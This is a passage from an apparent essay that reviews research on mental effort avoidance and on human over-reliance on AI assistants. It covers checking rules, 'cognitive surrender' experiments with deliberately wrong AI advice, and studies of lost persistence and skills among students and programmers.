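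Wanting to finish sooner doesn't explain why people chose the easier deck, since they believed that the session would last an hour whatever they did. Wanting to avoid mistakes doesn't fully explain it either, since 14 people made mistakes more often with the easier deck and still chose it 80 percent of the time. Even the 12 people who said they had never noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71 percent of the time, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters.

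In another of the experiments, sixteen people chose between subtraction problems that required carrying a digit and problems that did not. They chose the easier kind 73 percent of the time. Seven of them reliably preferred it, and the other nine had no clear preference.

Later studies mostly agree. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65 percent of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 people chose a simple colour task more often than one that involved judging quantities. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were fairly indifferent between two tasks of similar difficulty, and some preferred the harder one. People seem to have a moderate preference for less mental work, but they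 may not act on it when the difference in effort is small.

In the study of 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (the correlation was .21), so this preference isn't simply a sign of low ability. But Kool and colleagues found, in a test of only 19 people, that those who slowed down most when switching tasks were also the most likely to avoid switching. Perhaps people avoid the particular kinds of work they find hard, and more intelligent people are quicker to notice which option is easier.

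Many people also do crosswords for fun. Kool and colleagues compare these people to weightlifters, who accept effort for the sake of something else they enjoy. One might object that this reasoning could explain any behaviour. Kool and colleagues reply that their theory still predicts that people will choose the easier task when the rewards are equal.

### When is it rational not to think?

According to the main rival to the miser account, people do avoid effort, but this isn't usually a fault. Thinking takes time and attention that people could use for something else, so the best method isn't always the most accurate one. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who have developed this idea as "resource rationality", assess a way of thinking by how well it uses a person's limited time and mental capacity.

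Both accounts predict that people will often take shortcuts. Their predictions differ more when the stakes rise, because a rational person should then think harder, but someone who saves effort out of habit may not.

Kool and colleagues tested the effect of rewards with a game in which people won by either filling or emptying a board. Sometimes the board changed suddenly, making the other goal quicker, but switching goals meant reversing the rule for which key to press. Without payment, people pursued the slower goal 43 percent of the time after such a change, compared with 34 percent at the start of a game, when they had no earlier goal to abandon. In a follow-up experiment that paid 1 or 10 cents for each completed game, the figures were 32 and 30 percent, not a significant difference. Even a cent seems to have been enough to make people switch, although the paid and unpaid players were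 in separate experiments.

People also vary their effort in more ordinary choices. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film made little effort when all the options were attractive, and more when the options were less appealing and a good one was worth finding. Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite other research suggesting that people reliably exert mental control only when they have an incentive. Students who take the CRT for a study usually lose nothing by answering 10 cents, so their mistakes may be poor evidence of how they would check a bill.

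A preference for easy tasks could be a by-product of efficient design rather than laziness. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a computer model that learns to stay close to its default responses unless a task requires something else. The model also tends to choose the less demanding of two tasks.

Stanovich accepts that shortcuts usually get people close to the right answer, but he objects that modern life often demands more precision, and that advertisers and others exploit people who don't provide it. For example, "96% fat free" sells better than "contains only 4% fat". A shortcut that works in one setting can therefore harm people in another, and they may not notice that the setting has changed.

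The rational account also risks explaining any behavior at all. If a man signs a mortgage without reading it, we could always say that he must find reading contracts extremely unpleasant. To show that he was rational, we would need to measure how unpleasant he finds it without relying on his decision to sign, and show that this outweighed what he stood to lose.

### A rule for checking an answer

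The rational account suggests a simple rule for deciding whether to check an answer from a source such as an AI assistant. This is an illustration and not a finding from an experiment. Check the answer when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the source is right, *d* is the chance that a check would catch an error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss a person can expect to avoid by checking.

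Suppose Ruth asks her assistant how much luggage she can take on a flight, and a wrong answer would cost her $100 at the airport. Checking the airline's website would take her a minute, which she values at 50 cents. She might misread the page, so she would catch an error only 80 percent of the time.

| Chance the assistant is right | Expected gain from checking | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
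| 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.001 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.08 | $0.50 | No |

With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is right more than about 99.4 percent of the time. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time would probably feel much the same to Ruth as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time, because she would seldom catch either in a mistake. She could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still check too little because she overestimated *p*, which would be a failure of metacognition rather than effort.

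The rule also assumes that checking never makes things worse. But Ruth might misread the website and reject an answer that was right. If the assistant is right 99.9 percent of the time and she wrongly overruled it once in every thousand correct answers, losing $100 each time, her expected loss would be about 10 cents. That is more than the 8 cents she would gain from checking, so she would be better off not checking even if it took no time.

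Stanovich's three causes of error affect different parts of the rule. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge has a low *d*, because she could read a bad answer carefully and still miss the error. Someone with less ability may have both a low *d* and a high *c*, since checking takes her longer. An unwilling person could check well with little effort but doesn't, even when the gain outweighs the effort.

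A reminder of the stakes might persuade the person who is unwilling to check, but it wouldn't help the one who lacks the knowledge to do so. Ruth may have a lot to lose and little ability to judge the assistant's argument about the job offer. She might do better to ask a friend who has made a similar move than to read the argument again.

### How learning changes the answer

The rule treats a check as useful only if it catches an error. But checking a correct answer can also teach a person something, so we can add a term *V* for the value of what she learns:

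(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* + *V* > *c*

Suppose a trainee bookkeeper asks an assistant to work out the tax on an invoice. The assistant is right 99.9 percent of the time on such questions, and the other figures are the same as for Ruth's flight. Checking would save the trainee an expected 8 cents and cost her 50, so without *V* she shouldn't check.

But if she works through the calculation herself, she will get a little better at spotting mistakes. Suppose this raises her chance of catching an error from 80 to 81 percent, and she will later check 200 answers from a source that is wrong 5 percent of the time. The practice is then worth 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $100, or $10. The total benefit is $10.08, so she should check. An experienced bookkeeper who would learn nothing from the same calculation should accept the answer.

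The value of practice depends on what the trainee will do later. If her 200 later answers also came from a source that was right 99.9 percent of the time, *V* would be only 20 cents and the total benefit 28 cents, which is still less than the cost. Practice is worth much more if she will have to use a worse tool, or none. Its value also depends on how she checks, because asking a second assistant might catch an error just as well but would teach her much less about tax.

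Stanovich says most of us are "cultural freeloaders", who benefit from knowledge and ways of reasoning that other people worked out. This is usually sensible, since few people could rediscover probability theory. But a learner can easily neglect the benefit of thinking a problem through herself, because she feels the effort now and gains from it only later. She may also never find out what she has missed, since the answers she accepts without checking are mostly right.

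### Do misers search more?

In 2015 Nathaniel Barr and colleagues found that people who think less analytically use smartphones more to search for information. Stupple and colleagues also list less reliance on smartphones for information as a correlate of higher CRT scores. One explanation is that people who dislike thinking look things up instead, but a correlation alone can't show this.

Causation could also run the other way. People who look everything up may get less practice at working things out, and so become less inclined to try. Or something else could cause both. A person who knows little mathematics, for example, is likely to score badly on the CRT and to need to look more things up, even if she is willing to think. On the rational account, she may even be right to search more, because working out the answer herself would take her longer and be less likely to succeed.

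Researchers could test whether searching makes people less analytic by randomly assigning some people to search much less for several months and testing everyone's thinking before and after. Experiments in which people take the CRT with an AI assistant can show how the assistant's answers affect theirs at the time, but not whether years of asking it questions would change how they think without it.

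## Does easy access to answers encourage procedural responding?

Procedural responding means carrying out the steps that yield an answer (ask, copy, submit) without working out why it is right. For example, two trainee bookkeepers might hand in the same correct tax figure, but one worked through the calculation while the other responded procedurally, pasting the invoice into an AI assistant and copying the result. Researchers can't tell from the figure alone which trainee did this, so they have to look for other signs.

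If easy access to answers encourages procedural responding, people who have it should try less to remember or work out an answer before they ask. They should also spend less time on each problem, and their answers should follow the source whether it is right or wrong. None of these signs is conclusive, since someone may be quick because they know the subject, or may accept a wrong answer because they studied the explanation and found it convincing.

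### Do people still try to answer from memory?

In 2015 Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko published an experiment on whether internet access affects what people say they know. Risko's *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* explains that people read general knowledge questions, such as one about the capital of France, and said whether they thought they knew the answer. When they had internet access, they had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. Fortune (2015) reports that about 100 people took part and that access made them about 5 percent more likely to say they didn't know. According to the Irish news site The Journal, they also felt they knew less in some contexts.

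The University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* suggests that this small effect may reflect a wish to confirm an answer or satisfy curiosity, not necessarily laziness. Someone who is fairly sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra might say "I don't know" so that they can check. The result is also compatible with Ward's finding that Google users became more confident in their memories, because Ward's participants rated themselves after seeing the answers.

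Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin looked more directly at whether people try to remember. They had one group answer a set of questions from memory and another group look the answers up, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016). Everyone then got easier questions and could use Google if they wanted. People who had used the internet the first time were more likely to use it again, even when they had to get off a sofa to use a slow, old iPod touch.

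They also spent less time trying to remember before they searched. Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release about the research, reports that 30 percent of those who had used the internet didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory. That is good evidence of a short-term habit. But the comparison group had just practised answering from memory, which may have made them keener to continue, so the difference between the groups may overstate how much searching discouraged people from using their memory. Memory researchers also cite the study as evidence that people often avoid the internet when it would probably help them.

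An AI assistant can give an answer to almost anything, so a person may also stop noticing when she ought to leave a question blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation, because they expected a language model to get these wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask an AI declined 6 percent. In a replication that used wrong answers written in advance, the rates were 44 and 3 percent.

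In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 28 percent of the questions right, and people with it got 10 percent. Yet average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. People declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without AI.

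Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. The researchers also tried some of the best models then available. These all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to them had reason to expect a decent answer. Being willing to answer after receiving advice is therefore less worrying than being 76 percent confident about a detail the model had made up.

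Access made people more likely to say "I don't know" in Ferguson's experiment but less likely to say it in Marcoccia's experiments. This is because Ferguson's participants got to see the answer if they said "I don't know", whereas for Marcoccia's participants, saying it meant giving no answer. Both results are consistent with people thinking less about whether they know something and more about whether they can get an answer.

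### How often do people follow wrong answers?

The most direct evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which proposes adding a "System 3", reasoning by AI outside the brain, to the fast and slow thinking of dual-process theory. Shaw and Nave's theory predicts "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which she hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave's example, in a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), is using a calculator for a particular sum.

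Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), each with a tempting wrong answer. Those with access to AI could use or ignore a GPT-4o chat window beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the AI give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, and briefly explain it.

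In Study 1, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. People without AI got 45.8 percent of the problems right. People with access got 71.0 percent right when the AI was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent right when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include problems on which they never opened the chat.

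The AI clearly influenced people's answers, but the 79.8 percent figure overstates its influence. The AI's wrong answer was always one that people are tempted to give anyway. For example, if the AI says the ball costs 10 cents, the experiment counts someone who had already thought of 10 cents as following its advice. People without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, presumably often by giving these same answers.

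We can estimate how many answers the AI changed from right to wrong. Suppose that without the AI's advice, people would have got 45.8 percent right on every problem, whether or not they chose to consult it. When the AI was set to be wrong, they consulted it on 52.8 percent of the problems and left it alone on the other 47.2 percent. If *x* is the percentage they got right when they consulted it:

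0.472 × 45.8 + 0.528 × *x* = 31.5

*x* ≈ 18.7

Consulting a wrong AI therefore reduced accuracy from about 46 percent to about 19 percent. People followed its wrong answer about 80 of every 100 times they consulted it, but in about two-thirds of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway. The loss of 27 points is still large, though the estimate is rough because people may have consulted the AI mainly on the problems they found hardest.

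### Did they stop thinking, or did the explanation persuade them?

When people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classify their response by the answer they then gave. Across the three studies, people followed the AI's answer 73.2 percent of the time, which counts as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 percent of cases, they rejected it but still got the problem wrong.

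The theory is about how closely people scrutinize the AI's answers, but these categories describe only the answers people give. A person who copied "10 cents" without reading the explanation counts as surrendering, and so does a person who read it twice and made the same mistake as the AI. Only the first is responding procedurally. To tell them apart, researchers could ask people to explain their answers or to solve a similar problem without help.

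*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that explanations matter. Students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then an AI adviser argued for one of the answers. In the third experiment, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation with the adviser, 42 percent of students changed their answers, compared with 17 percent after a message that only said the wrong answer was correct.

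If these students had simply been copying, the bare message should have worked about as well as the conversation. Many seem instead to have listened to the AI's reasons and accepted bad ones. But the conditions favored persuasion over copying, because the students were already sure of their answers and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A student who has no idea how to solve a problem may need much less persuading.

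Teachers can help students who copy answers without reading them by requiring them to explain what they wrote. This won't help students who read a bad argument and believe it, because they can repeat the argument as their explanation. They need to know enough about the subject to see what is wrong with it.

### Were people too confident?

In Study 1, people with access to AI had an average confidence of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Getting more wrong answers from the AI didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

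Some of this extra confidence was justified. If we average the problems the AI got right and those it got wrong, people with access got about 51 percent correct, around five points more than people without it. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and people without AI were probably overconfident already.

In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each problem. They were more confident with AI available (82.2) than on a problem they did without it (77.5), and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, the answers they were more confident in were more likely to be correct. Someone who rechecked only the answers she doubted would catch some of her mistakes but miss many.

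### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make people rely more on the AI, but participants with the limit opened the chat on 49.9 percent of problems, compared with 53.9 percent for those without it. On one problem that everyone did without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent.

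Among people who used the chat at least twice, those in a hurry got 71.3 percent right when the AI was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Those with no time limit got 80.0 and 20.4 percent. Compared with accuracy when working alone, a correct AI raised hurried people's accuracy more (by about 39 points rather than 33) and a wrong one lowered it less (by about 21 points rather than 27), because they would have made more mistakes without it. The comparison is imperfect, since people chose how often to use the chat.

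In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

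Incentives and feedback didn't reduce the harm from wrong advice. They raised accuracy from 30.7 to 45.5 percent when the AI was wrong, but from 42.4 to 64.2 percent on the problem people did without AI. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. These differences are imprecise, because each person did only one problem without AI. They suggest that people with a reason to try harder did better overall, but were still much less accurate with wrong advice than without AI.

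Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. If people follow wrong advice to avoid effort, as the miser account holds, money should help. But if they follow it because they don't realize the adviser is unreliable, they need feedback.

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately. Students had four conversations with an AI that was either always right or always wrong, and then a fifth in which it argued for a wrong answer. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67 percent accepted the wrong answer if the AI had always been right before, compared with 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which is not a significant difference, so these students couldn't tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one.

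Money alone has some effect too. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. When reminded of this before every question, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and got 16 percent right rather than 11 percent. They also left questions blank more often, but still only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people who had the same incentives but no AI.

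Overall, feedback seems to have made a bigger difference than money, which suggests that people follow bad advice partly because they don't know it is bad. They may be willing to check an answer but overestimate how often the adviser is right. Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the AI from the start, and did so less only when they saw that it had been wrong.

Outside a laboratory, people often get no such feedback. If Ruth turns down the job because the assistant advised her to, she will never find out how she would have liked living in the other city. Even when people can get feedback, they don't make full use of it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students saw the AI give four wrong answers in a row. On the next question, which they felt unsure about, 61 percent still accepted its answer.

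### Who follows wrong advice?

In Shaw and Nave's combined data, the AI's errors affected accuracy more among people who trusted AI more, and less among people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The results for trust were the most consistent. In Study 2, for instance, trust strongly predicted whether people followed the AI, but intelligence and need for cognition did not.

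Participants answered the questions about trust after finishing the problems. Someone who had just relied on the AI for most of the problems might have reported trusting it partly because she had relied on it, so these results don't show that trust came before reliance.

The result for intelligence suggests that not all surrender is laziness. An intelligent person may reject "10 cents" because she tries harder, or because the same effort is more likely to reveal the mistake. Need for cognition more closely measures willingness to make an effort. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on it were also the best at resisting persuasion.

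### When is it worth following the AI?

Following an AI isn't foolish in itself. We can use Shaw and Nave's results to estimate how accurate an AI must be for people to do better with it than without it. If *a* is the proportion of problems on which the AI is right, and people behave as they did in Study 1, access makes no difference to their accuracy when:

*a* × 71.0 + (1 − *a*) × 31.5 = 45.8

*a* = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

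People would therefore benefit from access to the AI if it were right more than about 36 percent of the time. The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds for people with and without incentives and feedback.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
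| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The better people do on their own, the more accurate an AI has to be to help them. People who were given incentives and feedback got almost two-thirds of the problems right by themselves, so an AI that was right half the time was no use to them.

The calculation assumes that people would follow a better or worse AI just as often as they followed this one. This is more plausible when they get no feedback. With feedback, they would probably consult an AI more if it always succeeded and stop consulting it if it failed most of the time.

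If an AI were right 95 percent of the time and people used it as they did in Study 1, they would get about 69 percent of the problems right, compared with 95 percent if they copied every answer. With an AI that good, they would lose more by ignoring it than by trusting it too much, at least if all that matters is the number of correct answers.

That is often all that matters to someone who just needs the answer, so procedural responding can be sensible for them. But it can be a bad way to study, because a student is supposed to learn something from the problem. For a student, as for the trainee bookkeeper in the previous section, the practice of working through an answer may be worth the effort even when the answer is almost certainly right.

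### Is this just deference to a confident adviser?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues accept Shaw and Nave's results but don't think cognitive surrender is new. Philosophers have long studied epistemic deference, in which a person adopts someone else's judgment without working out the reasons for it. A patient does this when she accepts a diagnosis she doesn't understand, as does a manager who takes a colleague's recommendation because the colleague sounds sure.

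They predict that people would have behaved much the same way if a confident human adviser had given them the same answers. AI advice may be faster and easier to get, but they argue that this is only a difference of degree and doesn't require adding a new system to our theory of the mind. This objection doesn't depend on the rival theory they defend, the System 0 account.

They also argue that AI can't be both a third system of the mind and something people surrender to, because people surrender to something outside themselves, not to their own intuitions. Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the brain, and could reply that they mean only that it takes part in people's decisions. But that reply would bring their view close to the embedded view.

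Shaw and Nave's experiments don't show whether people defer to AI differently than they defer to other people, because none of them included a human adviser. A good test would give everyone the same answers and explanations, but tell half of them that these came from an AI and half that they came from a mathematics teacher. If people followed both equally often, the objection would be right about these problems. If they followed the AI more often, its reputation would be influencing them in addition to the advice itself.

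The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues is a partial test. People relied on AI advisers 83 percent of the time and on human advisers 65 percent of the time, and a good record increased reliance on AI more than reliance on people. However, the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well, so the difference could be due to the quality of the advice rather than a greater readiness to believe a machine.

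Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite Glickman and Sharot, who found that AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did. They use this finding to argue that AI's influence goes beyond ordinary deference. If that is right, we should be less sure of their prediction that a confident human would have had the same effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

The objection is a good one against System 3, since explaining these experiments doesn't require a third system. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because even ordinary deference can be harmful. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) also treat excessive reliance on automated systems as a form of deference. They argue that it is wrong in high-stakes decisions because it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgment. How often people defer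 can also matter, and any student can ask an AI assistant for the answer to every homework problem, which few could do with a mathematics teacher.

### Do students spend less time on problems?

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, covering fifth-grade mathematics to college algebra. They didn't know which students had used AI, so they compared two types of problem. Students could easily paste word problems into a chatbot, but graph problems required them to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

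After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems, and the gap grew steadily. After eleven quarters, the relative decline was 26.9 percent for college students, 31.3 percent for high school students and only 9.0 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Times for graph problems stayed stable, which makes it less likely that students were rushing everything.

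The researchers then examined a separate set of 12.2 million responses from a placement test, which colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Students' response times for word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests, but there was no such change on supervised ones. If students had simply become faster at word problems, they should have been faster under supervision too. The difference is good evidence that many students were using AI on unsupervised tests, and it makes AI a likely explanation for the shorter study times.

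Spending less time doesn't have to mean learning less, because a clear explanation from an assistant might help a student understand the problem sooner. To examine this, Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 responses to randomly assigned placement questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25 percent over the eleven quarters. A student who previously had an even chance of getting a question right would now have about a 43 percent chance. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise an even chance to about 65 percent.

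They argue that only AI use is likely to explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But the two changes could have different causes. Students might have become worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading, and also used AI on unsupervised tests. The rise in unsupervised scores is convincing evidence of AI use during tests, but it doesn't show that AI use during study caused the fall in supervised scores.

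The researchers acknowledge that the study-time data and the test data come from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who hurried through their word problems were the ones who later did badly. The estimated fall in supervised scores is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has an interest in how people see it, although it isn't obvious that these results make it look good.

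Rismanchian and colleagues describe the pattern as a sign of large-scale cognitive surrender. It fits procedural responding well, especially the shorter times and weaker supervised results together. But we can't tell from the time a student spent on a problem whether she copied the answer or read the explanation first. The comparison may also become less useful as AI systems get better at reading graphs and controlling browsers. If some students already used AI for graph problems, the study would have underestimated how much AI changed their behaviour.

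### What can surveys add?

People's survey answers about how they think while using AI may not be reliable. Rismanchian and colleagues describe their earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. People may also find it hard to judge how much they thought about an answer.

In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that office workers and other professionals who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. In another survey that year, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more also offloaded more and scored lower on critical thinking. The first result relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking and the second is a correlation, so neither shows that AI made anyone think less. For example, a worker may check AI's answers less because she uses it for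 easy tasks, where she has good reason to be confident in it.

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. One of their measures, "need for understanding", relates more closely to procedural responding. Students with a low need for understanding are satisfied once they can carry out a procedure correctly, while those with a high need are uncomfortable until they grasp why it works.

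Students who used AI more in their courses reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need for understanding. The link was strongest for reflection (a standardized coefficient of −0.66) and weakest for need for understanding (−0.21). The confidence interval printed beside the last figure, 0.09 to 0.34, is presumably missing its minus signs. Students with more experience of AI were no less affected, and those who enjoyed technology and felt confident with computers seemed more at risk.

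Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that regular AI use may weaken students' intellectual habits, which then leads them to rely on AI even more, but they acknowledge that a single survey can show only associations. The weak association with need for understanding could easily run the other way. Long before they had an AI assistant, some students were content to get the right answer without knowing why it was right, and they would have had the most reason to start using one.

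## Does relying on AI weaken what people can do without it?

Someone who relies on an AI assistant's answers without working them out can do well as long as the assistant is available. A trainee bookkeeper who has copied her tax figures from it for a year may be stuck when it stops working, either because she never learned the calculation or because she has forgotten it. Some people fear a more general decline, in which she would also find it harder to concentrate or to keep several numbers in mind in any task.

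Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, treat losing skills and losing basic cognitive abilities as separate worries. People learn and maintain skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, through practice. Basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are general capacities that people use in every skill. Cash and colleagues think that handing all the practice of a skill to AI will almost certainly weaken that skill, but they see much less reason to expect harm to basic abilities.

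The two claims need different evidence. To show that AI had weakened the bookkeeper's skill, researchers would have to compare her unaided tax calculations with those of trainees who had practised without AI or, if the claim is that she lost a skill she once had, with her own earlier ones. To show that AI had weakened her working memory, they would have to test her on something unrelated to bookkeeping, probably after she had used AI for years. Most experiments so far have tested people within about an hour, on the kind of task they had just been doing.

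### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could get the answer just by asking. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

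The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
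| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from the assistant. The remaining control group was therefore probably better at fractions than the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

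Giving up explains only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71 percent of the final problems they attempted, compared with 83 percent for the control group. The AI users had also had less practice, since the control group had worked through 12 problems alone and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

At the end of the second experiment, people with access to AI said how they had mainly used it.

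| Use of AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for answers scored 24 points lower than those who ignored it, but asking for answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Those who ignored the AI also scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had used AI. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined, and a pretest of three easy problems could have missed this.

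Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. As a whole, the group with access scored 6 points below the control group. If AI affected only the 61 percent who used it to get answers, their average loss was:

6 / 0.61 ≈ 10 points

This is still a sizeable effect for a session of about a quarter of an hour, but it is less than half of 24.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. The first is that an assistant that solves a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder than before. The second is that people who let the assistant do the work don't find out what they can do themselves. On the first explanation, each shortcut would make the next one more attractive, which would be especially worrying if people are already cognitive misers. But the experiments tested neither explanation. People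 may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and nobody checked whether they still gave up sooner an hour later.

### Programmers learning something new

The adults in the fraction experiments had presumably learned fractions at school, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something for the first time. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

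The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not significant. However, all 26 programmers with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, some involving the concepts on the quiz, and had to fix them themselves. Getting stuck seems to have been useful practice, as the Bjorks' idea of desirable difficulties would predict.

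Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
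| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 programmers in the last three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the 12 in the first three groups averaged about 33 percent. This suggests that using an assistant doesn't necessarily prevent learning, but the programmers chose their own methods, and those who understood the subject better may have asked better questions. The score of 86 percent comes from two people.

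The programmers who kept asking AI to fix their code took the longest and asked many questions, yet they learned the least. Spending time and asking questions evidently doesn't protect learning if the assistant diagnoses every problem. Other novices had similar trouble in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). After they had built a working application with unrestricted AI, the researchers removed code that handled delays and failures. When the novices looked for the fault, they concentrated on the buttons and screens instead of the code that fetched the data.

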